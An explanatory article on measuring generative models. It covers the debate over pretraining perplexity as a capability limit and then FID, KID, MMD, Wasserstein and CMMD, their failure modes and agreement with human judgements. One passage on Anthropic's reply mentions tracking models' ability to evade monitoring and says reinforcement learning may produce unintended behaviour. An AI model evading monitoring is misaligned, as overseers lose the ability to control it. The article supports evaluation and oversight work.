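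OpenAI also released its own measurements. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. They are low partly because of the test data, which Raschka describes as held-out code.

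Some objections concerned the measurement itself. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had not corrected for a new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If so, and if the new tokens were longer, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, as Model B does in the table above. The post also reported a concern that the shape of the curve was an artefact, but considered this unlikely. It still supported publishing perplexity, mainly to follow progress within one family of models.

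Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Kaplan's main objection was that pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback to solve problems and write code.

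*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
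| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives two further objections. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

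*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured how much progress is not reflected in perplexity. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data that appeared after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, and corrected for tokenisers. At a fixed perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

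The study also tested the complaint that measuring perplexity on code favours recent models because they train on more of it. Perplexities on the three kinds of data correlated strongly, and the choice between them did not change the main result. Correlations between individual datasets were less consistent. Perplexity can also fail to reflect capability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

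OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves don't show which company's pretrained models predict text better. As Faisal reports, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Comparing loss levels would require the same unseen texts and a common unit such as bits per byte. Ivanov's study shows that this can be done for open models. Even then, the result would measure how well the models predict text before reinforcement learning, and the OpenAI figures show how much can change afterwards.

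### Testing FID against a known distribution

KL divergence becomes fully computable if the researcher chooses the true distribution. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) did this by sampling 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a network trained on ImageNet photographs that can compute the exact probability of any image it might produce. They used these images as the "real" data, 70,000 for training and 30,000 for testing.

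They trained two types of model in several sizes: PixelSnail, which generates an image one pixel at a time, and VD-VAE, which builds it from hidden variables. They saved each model every five epochs (passes through the training data), which gave them a mixture of weak and strong models. For each one, they estimated KL(p || q) by averaging log p(x) − log q(x) over the test images. They also computed the reverse divergence, KL(q || p), which averages over the model's own samples and penalises implausible output. The reverse divergence can't be computed directly for real photographs, because it requires p(x) for every generated image.

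They then used Kendall's τ to compare how different measures ranked models trained for 15 to 45 epochs. The value of τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, (1 + τ) ÷ 2 is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order.

| Measure compared with KL(p \|\| q) | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.89 | 94% |
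| FID corrected for finite sample size | 0.81 | 90% |
| KID, an MMD on Inception features | 0.78 | 89% |
| FID | 0.70 | 85% |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 79% |

FID follows the true divergence well enough to separate weak models from strong ones. It is less dependable for close competitors, since it ranks about one pair of models in seven in the opposite order to the true divergence. FID also fluctuated during training after both divergences had nearly levelled off. Betzalel and colleagues recommend dropping the Inception Score and replacing ordinary FID with the corrected version.

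FID can disagree with KL without being wrong. In the example of Theis and colleagues, 99% noise would barely change KL but would strongly affect FID. However, reverse KL would also penalise the noise heavily, and for these models it agrees with KL more closely than any of the Inception-based scores do. This suggests that likelihood and sample quality did not diverge much here, and FID's fluctuations look more like measurement noise than sensitivity to something KL does not capture. One reason may be that all the models were trained to maximise likelihood or a bound on it. Theis and colleagues had suggested that the link between likelihood and sample quality might disappear among models with other training objectives.

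### Models with no computable likelihood

Betzalel and colleagues could not include GANs in this test because a GAN's generator turns random numbers into an image but provides no way to calculate q(x) for a given photograph. In many designs, the generator also receives far fewer random numbers than the image has pixel values. Its possible outputs then form a thin surface in the space of all images, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. Without added noise, the log-likelihood of real data would be minus infinity however good the samples looked.

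Language models and pixel-by-pixel image models give exact likelihoods, because the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Models with hidden variables, such as VD-VAE, usually provide only a lower bound on log-likelihood, and comparing that bound with another model's exact value can make the first model look worse than it is. Energy-based models assign each sample an unnormalised score, and the constant that would turn these scores into probabilities is generally too hard to compute. Diffusion models allow at least a bound, and Gao and colleagues compared diffusion samplers by likelihood, so Betzalel and colleagues simplify when they group diffusion models with GANs as models that return no likelihood.

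Researchers once tried to approximate missing likelihoods with Parzen window estimates. The evaluator generates perhaps 10,000 samples, places a small bell curve around each and uses the sum of the curves as a substitute for q. Theis and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where higher estimates should indicate better models. A GAN scored 225 nats and samples from the true distribution scored 243, but a simple model based on k-means, a method for grouping similar images, scored 313. Because a crude model can score higher than the data's own distribution, the estimate cannot replace likelihood, and a comparison that includes GANs has to use sets of samples directly.

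## What do distances between distributions measure?

Distances between sets of samples don't require q(x). They also treat near misses differently from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. If every real value is 0, a model that always outputs 0.01 and a model that always outputs 100 both have an infinite divergence from the data, although 0.01 is nearly right. *Evaluation metrics for generative models*, a text on simulations for particle physics, recommends distances that account for how far apart the points are.

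Three commonly used distances are the Wasserstein distance, MMD and the Fréchet distance. Evaluators usually compute them on feature vectors, so x and y in the formulas below are encoder outputs rather than raw images.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein-2 version uses squared distances:

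W2²(p, q) = min E‖x − y‖²

The minimum is over all ways of pairing points x from p with points y from q. For example, three real values might be 1, 2 and 6, and three generated values 4, 2 and 3. In one dimension, the best pairing matches the values in sorted order, so 1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 3, and 6 goes with 4. The squared gaps are 1, 1 and 4, and their average is 2.

Vectors of 2,048 numbers have no such order, so a program has to search for the best pairing. *MIND* avoids the search by using the sliced Wasserstein distance. The evaluator projects both sets of vectors onto a random line, sorts the projections and computes the one-dimensional distance. The score is the average distance over 100 to 1,000 such lines.

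### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that says how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as distant. The squared MMD combines three average similarities:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two independent real samples, and y and y′ are two independent generated ones. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If real samples resemble each other more than they resemble generated ones, the result is usually positive.

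With m real and n generated samples, the evaluator can estimate MMD² by

[1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j, because a vector's similarity to itself would inflate the average. This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples equals the true value at any sample size. A single estimate can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero.

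*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) also defines both MMD and the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses plain instead of squared distances, as the largest gap between a test function's average over real samples and its average over generated samples. Wasserstein-1 allows any test function whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, while MMD allows functions built from the kernel, up to a fixed size. For MMD, the best test function's value at any point is proportional to that point's average similarity to generated samples minus its average similarity to real ones. It is therefore positive where the model produces too many samples and negative where it produces too few.

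### The Fréchet distance and FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* because the Inception Score makes no use of real images. They started from the fact that two distributions are the same if the averages of every function in a sufficiently rich collection agree. FID uses only the averages that give the mean and the covariance:

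FD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The letters r and g stand for real and generated, μ is a mean vector, and Σ is a covariance matrix. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This expression equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance when both distributions are Gaussian. For other distributions it can only be equal or smaller. An FID calculation goes as follows:

1. Resize the reference images to the size that Inception-v3 expects, run the network on each image and keep the 2,048 numbers from its penultimate layer.
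2. Average these vectors to get μr, which also has 2,048 entries.
3. Compute Σr, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries. The diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together.
4. Do the same for the generated images to get μg and Σg.
5. Subtract the two means, square the 2,048 differences and add them up.
6. Multiply the two covariance matrices, take the matrix square root of the product and compute the trace term.
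7. Add the results of steps 5 and 6.

The covariance entries matter because a generator can match the mean and variance of every feature and still combine the features wrongly. Suppose an encoder has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in the real images and 0 in the generated ones. The means contribute nothing to the distance, but the trace term is 2 + 2 − 2(√1.8 + √0.2) = 0.42, where 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues of the real covariance matrix.

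### Three distances on the same numbers

With a single feature, the Fréchet formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Let the real distribution be N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model produce N(1, 4). The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the distance is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

If we multiply every feature by 10, the distributions become N(0, 100) and N(10, 400), and the distance becomes 10² + (10 − 20)² = 200, even though the images and the information in the features are the same. The Fréchet distance therefore has no absolute unit, and a value of 2 or 200 does not indicate a good or bad model without something to compare it with.

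A third pair shows a different weakness. A coin flip that gives −1 or +1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, like N(0, 1), so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. Yet the coin flip has only two possible values, while N(0, 1) is continuous.

The table compares the distances on these examples. The cubic kernel is (1 + xy)³, the one-feature version of the kernel used in the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an alternative to FID. The Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth of 1.

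| Distributions | Squared Wasserstein-2 | Fréchet distance | MMD², cubic kernel | MMD², Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 4) | 2 | 2 | 220 | 0.159 |
| The same, with features multiplied by 10 | 200 | 200 | about 169 million | 0.025 |
| Coin flip and N(0, 1) | 0.404 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

For the coin flip, moving all negative values to −1 and all positive values to +1 turns the Gaussian into the two-valued distribution with the smallest possible average squared move. That average is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.404.

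The values in the cubic kernel's column come from expanding the kernel. In one dimension, its MMD² equals three times the squared difference in the mean of x, plus three times the squared difference in the mean of x², plus the squared difference in the mean of x³. For the first row, these differences are 1, 4 and 13, which gives 3 + 48 + 169 = 220. For the coin flip, all three differences are zero, so the MMD² is zero even though the mean of x⁴ is 1 for the coin and 3 for the Gaussian.

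Rescaling reduces the Gaussian-kernel value because nearly all pairs of points are now far apart relative to the fixed bandwidth. Widening the bandwidth tenfold would return the value to 0.159. Statisticians often choose the bandwidth based on the samples, but *Evaluation metrics for generative models* uses fixed polynomial kernels to keep the measure standard and reproducible.

### What does a distance of zero prove?

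If the Wasserstein distance between two feature distributions is zero, the distributions are identical. The same is true of MMD if its kernel is characteristic, which *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) defines as giving an MMD of zero only for equal distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. But with a constant kernel, MMD is zero for any two distributions, and with the dot product, it compares only their means.

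A Fréchet distance of zero means only that two distributions have the same mean and covariance. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows that every feature distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance is at distance zero from some different distribution. If the feature distribution isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, an example can be built from independent coin flips along its main axes, shifted and scaled to match its mean and variances.

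*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by comparing a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, with variance σ² in each direction, to a distribution made of four smaller clouds. The smaller clouds are centred at a distance λ above, below, left and right of the origin. Each has a variance of σ² − λ²/2, so the overall covariance stays the same as they move apart (*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, 2024). The Fréchet distance was zero at all seven stages of the experiment, while MMD rose from 0 to 244.9.

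Chen demonstrated the problem by taking 512 images of random noise and adjusting their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of an ImageNet reference set. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of real photographs that were not in the reference set. (Both values are high because 512 images are very few for FID.) KID also failed to distinguish the noise from the photographs, with estimates of practically zero for both.

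These images are an extreme case because the optimisation targeted the same reference set that Chen then used for scoring, and ordinary generators do not learn this way. The experiment proves that a low FID is not enough to show that images are realistic, but it does not prove that the low FIDs in published work are usually uninformative.

Even a distance that is zero only for identical distributions can be greatly reduced without improving the images. *MIND* describes an attack on 4,096 copies of a single picture. Changes too small to see moved the copies' feature vectors towards a set of targets with the same mean and covariance as the real features. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, MMD with a Gaussian kernel to 12.2%, and the sliced Wasserstein distance to 31.1%. The guarantee for a characteristic kernel applies only when the true distance is exactly zero, so it doesn't limit how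 different two distributions at a small distance may look.

### Why can't samples prove equality?

Evaluators can only estimate the true distance from finite sets. Two samples from the same distribution will almost always differ a little, so a perfect generator rarely gets an estimate of exactly zero. An estimate can also miss a flaw. If one generated image in 100,000 is corrupted, a set of 50,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing no corrupted image, in which case no distance computed from that set can reveal the fault.

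A permutation test checks whether an observed distance is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator pools the real and generated vectors, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" among them, and recomputes the distance. If very few shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the two distributions probably differ. Chen compared two sets of real photographs this way, using 499 shuffles and a score that combines several measures of similarity. About a third of the shuffles gave at least as large a score, so the test provided no evidence of a difference.

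If a test finds no difference between two distributions, that isn't evidence that they are equal, because the test may have too little data to detect a real difference. In one of Chen's experiments, with 100 samples and 100 features, a test based on KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time when the spread of the data shrank by up to 25%.

The encoder imposes another limit, which more samples cannot remove. Suppose an encoder converts every photograph to greyscale before computing its features. A generator that produced only black-and-white versions of the photographs would have the same feature distribution as the colour originals, so the Wasserstein distance, the Fréchet distance and every MMD would be zero. These distances compare distributions of features, which determine the distribution of images only if different images always have different features.

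Real encoders lose information less neatly. CLIP is a network trained to match general images with their captions. According to *M3-Score* (2026), its features lack the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomy and disease in medical images. Two sets of X-rays could therefore be close in CLIP's feature space and still differ in ways that matter to a radiologist.

### KID and CMMD

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed KID in response to two problems with FID. A Gaussian fits Inception features poorly because they are never negative and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. FID also has no unbiased estimator. When the true distance is zero, an estimate can be too high but never too low.

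KID keeps the Inception features and replaces the Fréchet formula with MMD, using the kernel (xᵀy/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. This kernel also compares third moments, which include skewness, and has no bandwidth to tune. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should follow almost the same distribution. The KID estimate was already close to zero with 2,000 images per set, while FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 images and still falling. Because the cubic kernel isn't characteristic, a KID of zero means only that all moments up to the third agree, and it would also be zero for the coin flip.

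Jayasumana and colleagues designed their measure, CMMD, for newer models that produce pictures of almost anything from a text prompt. CMMD is an MMD on CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, multiplied by 1,000 to make the values easier to read. CLIP learned from 400 million images with text, whereas Inception-v3 learned from only about a million images, each with one prominent object.

They also tested the Gaussian assumption on Inception features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Three statistical tests rejected it, one by 19,023 standard deviations. The tests also rejected it for CLIP features. The Fréchet formula is still valid as a comparison of means and covariances, but these results mean that it does not give the true Wasserstein distance.

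Their main experiment used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in several steps. Model A ran all 24 low-resolution and 8 high-resolution steps, while Model B stopped after 20 low-resolution and 3 high-resolution steps. Each model produced one image for each of 1,633 prompts, and three people judged each pair without knowing which model had made which image.

| Measure | Model A, all steps | Model B, stopped early |
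|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won with human raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both favoured the model that people overwhelmingly rejected. In another test, Jayasumana and colleagues converted Muse's images into discrete codes, randomly replaced each code with a probability of 20%, and rebuilt the images. The damage was obvious, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

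FID responds correctly to simpler damage. Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise, black rectangles and swirling to celebrity faces, and FID rose steadily as they increased the amount of each. It also rose when they mixed ImageNet pictures into the faces. The Muse results therefore show that FID can fail on some kinds of damage, not that it is unrelated to image quality. The raters also compared single pairs of images, so their votes don't measure diversity.

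CMMD differs from FID in both its encoder and its formula, and the human test cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes. KID is a partial check because it also uses MMD but keeps the Inception features. KID also ranked the wrong model higher, so the new encoder probably explains more of CMMD's success than the switch from the Fréchet distance to MMD. However, KID and CMMD use different kernels, which may also explain some of the difference between their results.

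The Gaussian kernel's theoretical advantage may also matter little at the bandwidth CMMD uses. According to the supplement, CLIP vectors are scaled to length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4. With σ = 10, the kernel's value therefore lies between exp(−4/200), or 0.98, and 1. If the kernel is expanded as a series of polynomial terms, the squared difference between the means gets 200 times the weight of the squared difference between the second moments. In practice, CMMD is therefore close to a comparison of average CLIP vectors, although in principle it can distinguish any two distributions of them. Jayasumana and colleagues found that changing the bandwidth had little effect on the overall trends.

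### Samples and computing time

The distances with the strongest guarantees are not always the hardest to compute. In the table, n is the number of samples in each set and d is the number of features.

| Distance | What a true value of zero proves about the features | Growth in computing time | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-2 | Identical distributions | n³ or more in the worst case | Grows exponentially with d |
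| Sliced Wasserstein | Identical distributions | n log n per line, after projection | Does not depend on d, under mild assumptions |
| Fréchet | Same mean and covariance | nd² + d³ | Usually 10,000 to 50,000 for FID |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Identical distributions | n²d | Unbiased at any size, but noisy if small |
| MMD, cubic kernel | Same moments up to the third | n²d | Unbiased at any size, but noisy if small |

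The error of the ordinary Wasserstein estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many samples with two features and 1,024 times as many with ten. At the same rate, halving it with Inception's 2,048 features would require an impossible number of images. The Fréchet formula was originally attractive in practice because it avoided this problem.

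However, the Fréchet distance needs a covariance matrix with about 4.2 million entries. With no more images than features, this matrix cannot have full rank, so some directions in feature space appear to have no variation. Small samples also raise FID, so values from different sample sizes are not comparable. For a Stable Diffusion model, Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID, while CMMD gave consistent values with far fewer. Given the features of 30,000 images, the Fréchet distance took 7.0 seconds to compute and MMD took 0.07 seconds on the same hardware.

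The computation MMD requires grows with the square of the number of samples, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging it over small subsets, and they used 100 subsets of 1,000 images. *MIND* needed 5,000 images to separate generated from real ImageNet pictures reliably, while FID needed more than 10,000. With 5,000 images, MMD ranked degrees of blur and other damage as well as the sliced Wasserstein distance did, and FID was worse than both.

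An unbiased estimator can still miss many differences. Chen took real CIFAR-10 features, reduced them to 128 numbers per image, and altered them mildly or severely. Each set had 200 samples. A good measure should give the severely altered set the larger distance, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Change to the features | FID correct | KID correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98% | 100% |
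| Altered correlations | 100% | 100% |
| Reduced spread | 27% | 64% |
| Altered skewness, same mean and covariance | 50% | 61% |
| Heavier or lighter tails, same mean and covariance | 52% | 48% |

Both distances detect changes in the mean and in correlations very well. FID's results for skewness and tails are what its formula predicts, but KID did only slightly better than guessing on skewness even though its kernel includes third moments. FID's 27% for reduced spread is worse than guessing, probably because a smaller spread also reduces the sampling error that inflates FID in small sets. These sets are much smaller than those in most published comparisons, so the percentages illustrate which differences are hard to detect but don't estimate how often published rankings are wrong.

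### What do these distances gain over label-based scores?

Bedroom pictures, for which ImageNet's labels are of little use, provide a direct comparison. Bińkowski and colleagues trained several GANs on the LSUN bedrooms, varying the size of the critic (the GAN's second network), and scored 25,000 images from each. The table shows the scores for four of these models and for real test images.

| Source of images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | KID (lower is better) |
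|---|---|---|---|
| MMD GAN, large critic | 2.80 | 31.95 | 0.028 |
| WGAN-GP, large critic | 3.12 | 41.39 | 0.039 |
| Cramér GAN, small critic | 3.46 | 122.03 | 0.132 |
| WGAN-GP, small critic | 2.40 | 292.77 | 0.370 |
| Real test images | 2.36 | 2.49 | 0.000 |

The real photographs have the worst Inception Score, below even the small WGAN-GP, whose output Bińkowski and colleagues did not consider reasonably good. FID and KID both rank the real photographs far ahead of the four models and agree on the order of the models. They use the same Inception network as the Inception Score, but they compare generated bedrooms with real ones, so they only need the network's features to change when the pictures get better or worse, even though it has no suitable bedroom categories.

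The same formulas work for any dataset with a usable encoder. For handwritten digits, Bińkowski and colleagues replaced Inception with a small digit classifier, and *Late-Time Dynamics of Flow Matching* (2026) uses a classifier that produces 128 features per digit. The features need not come from a neural network. *Evaluation metrics for generative models* points out that particle physicists already have well-understood measurements of particle jets and showers, which may be easier to standardise and interpret than a network's output.

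That text also requires a test to work across datasets and data structures, such as images and sets of points. Partly for this reason, it objects to training a new classifier to separate each model's samples from real data. Two models would then be tested with different classifiers, so their results would come from different tests. Using a fixed encoder and a fixed distance avoids this problem.

Using the same formula does not make FID values comparable. In *Late-Time Dynamics of Flow Matching*, one method has an FID of 3.73 against real test digits. Projected GAN's FID on faces was 3.46. These values come from different features with different scales, so their closeness is no evidence that the two generators are about equally good.

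## How much does the result depend on the feature extractor?

FID uses Inception features from the layer just before the ImageNet class scores, each of which is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. Training therefore rewarded only features that help separate the classes, such as the markings of different dog breeds. ImageNet has no class for faces, so mismatched eyes in a portrait may have little effect on its feature vector, while a different hat could change it a lot. Any distance computed on these features reflects the same notion of similarity, whatever its formula and whichever dataset it is applied to.

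### Seat belts and bow ties

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured which parts of an image affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 50,000 real and 49,999 generated portraits, added one more generated portrait, and traced its effect on FID to regions of the picture. The most influential regions usually lay outside the face and coincided with the object Inception gave as the most likely class, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard. For pictures of cats, which ImageNet does include, the influential regions matched the animal much better, though background objects such as washbasins still had some effect.

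If FID depends this heavily on predicted classes, changing which classes appear should lower it without improving any image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted the real portraits in each predicted class, then kept only enough StyleGAN2 portraits to match each count. Without any change to the generator, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%. It fell by 8% to 11% on four other datasets.

In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 portraits and weighted them to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 portraits at random, using the weights as probabilities. The table shows the Fréchet distance for this weighted sample and for an unweighted random sample, with four different encoders.

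| Encoder | Training | Random selection | Weighted selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet with labels | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | ImageNet without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The selected portraits did not look obviously better, even though FID fell by two thirds, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough. The portraits with the largest weights and those with the smallest included realistic and visibly flawed faces in about equal proportions.

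The Inception distance was bound to fall most because the weights targeted Inception's features directly. The weights did not target ResNet-50's features, yet the ResNet-50 distance fell far more than the CLIP distance, which links the effect to ImageNet's classes. The drop also occurred with other distance formulas, with KID falling by 87.5% and a version using a Gaussian kernel by 88.1%.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator contains a network pretrained on ImageNet. On faces, it reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced more distorted faces and scored clearly worse on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe information leaked from the pretrained network and led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details. The Projected GAN in the earlier example of faces and bedrooms has the same kind of discriminator,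 which probably helps explain why it beat Unleashing Transformers on FID while people found its images less convincing.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for detecting failed training runs, tracking progress within a single run, and adjusting a model's settings. They advise caution when using it to compare models with very different designs or training methods, as published comparisons usually do.

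### What people said about 41 models

Stein and colleagues studied how often FID goes wrong in such comparisons. They collected 13 models trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, nine on faces and eight on bedrooms, and generated 100,000 images from most of them. They computed 17 metrics, using up to nine encoders for each.

The human experiment had 1,036 participants, at least 25 for each model. Each participant saw images from one model mixed with an equal number of real training images. Everyone practised on 40 images before judging 200, and learned the correct answer after each decision. If participants could not distinguish a model's images from real ones, their error rate would be 50%.

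Diffusion models had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces, diffusion models, GANs and transformers did not differ significantly. FID often favoured GANs instead.

| Dataset | Model | FID (lower is better) | FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.91 | 214.88 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | LDM (diffusion) | 4.29 | 112.40 | 30.9% |
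| ImageNet | BigGAN (GAN) | 7.94 | 401.22 | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | ADM (diffusion) | 11.84 | 203.45 | 26.6% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN (GAN) | 2.23 | 636.35 | 14.2% |
| Bedrooms | ADM with dropout (diffusion) | 2.20 | 59.64 | 38.7% |

The two bedroom models have nearly the same FID, but people confused one model's images with real ones nearly three times as often as the other's. Leaked ImageNet features may explain part of the GANs' advantage, since StyleGAN-XL also relies on ImageNet pretraining. They cannot explain all of it, because BigGAN has no pretrained component and still beats ADM on FID.

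Low diversity could also explain the diffusion models' worse FIDs, since FID, unlike the human ratings, responds to a lack of variety. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. Within ImageNet classes, GigaGAN matched the diversity of the training images less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than five of the six.

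Stein and colleagues also compared two versions of a diffusion model called DiT, one of which used much stronger guidance, a setting that makes images more typical of their class. In sets of 100 images per class, the stronger guidance reduced the effective number of different images from 14.2 to 5.6, while the human error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. FD-DINOv2 worsened from 79 to 99, reflecting the loss of variety, and FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. They acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 gives more weight to realism than to diversity. Someone who needs varied images might reasonably prefer FID in this case because it penalized the loss of variety more heavily.

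### Nine encoders

Stein and colleagues found that, with a given encoder, the Fréchet distance and KID's formula ranked the models in nearly the same order. Changing the encoder made a much larger difference. With Inception features, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with human judgements except on CIFAR-10.

ConvNeXt, a newer classifier, had the same problem as Inception. It was trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, but maps of the influential image regions showed the same narrow focus. The large version of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, all matched people's judgements much better. DreamSim, which combines encoders tuned on human judgements of similarity, also did much better, except on ImageNet.

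Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2. Its distances tracked the human ratings, and the image regions that influenced those distances covered the main objects as well as the rest of the scene. FD-DINOv2 also needed fewer images, with about the same relative error at 20,000 images as FID had at 50,000.

The task a feature extractor is trained on probably affects how well it agrees with people. SwAV and SimCLRv2 agreed poorly with people even though, like DINOv2, they are self-supervised (trained without labels), so self-supervision does not explain DINOv2's success. Both learned from the same ImageNet photographs as MAE, so the training images do not explain why their results differed from MAE's. SimCLRv2 learns to give similar vectors to heavily altered versions of a photograph, which may make it insensitive to some of the flaws that reveal a generated image.

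The extractor's size also matters, since a small version of CLIP agreed with people much less than the large one did. The experiment on weighted portraits used this small version, so its 4.3% drop is weaker evidence that the portraits had not improved than it would be with a better encoder. The small version is still sensitive to quality. Its distances for Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 differed by about 40%, in line with a visible difference in the faces.

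### CLIP on faces and bedrooms

Betzalel and colleagues had already recommended replacing Inception with CLIP, because researchers routinely use FID on celebrity faces and bedrooms, which look little like ImageNet. In one of their two tests, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of 20,000 real images and used it to find the least probable of 10,000 generated ones. For pictures of wild animals, the least probable images under CLIP features were often visibly wrong, while most of those found with Inception features looked like ordinary animals.

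The other test used 1,000 random projections to measure how closely the features follow a Gaussian distribution. A very small p-value means the features clearly depart from a Gaussian. For celebrity faces, the average p-value was 0.067 with CLIP and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ with Inception.

This second result is little evidence of a problem with faces in particular, because Inception's features failed the test even more clearly on ImageNet, the data it was trained on, with an average p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Features can also follow a Gaussian closely without containing any information about image quality. The outlier test is more relevant, but it used a small number of images.

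Human ratings provide a more direct test. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* recalculated how strongly several scores correlate with the human error rates from Stein and colleagues. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1, since a smaller distance should go with more human errors.

| Score | CIFAR-10 (13 models) | ImageNet (11) | Bedrooms (7) | Faces (9) |
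|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96 | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Fréchet distance, SimCLRv2 | −0.37 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
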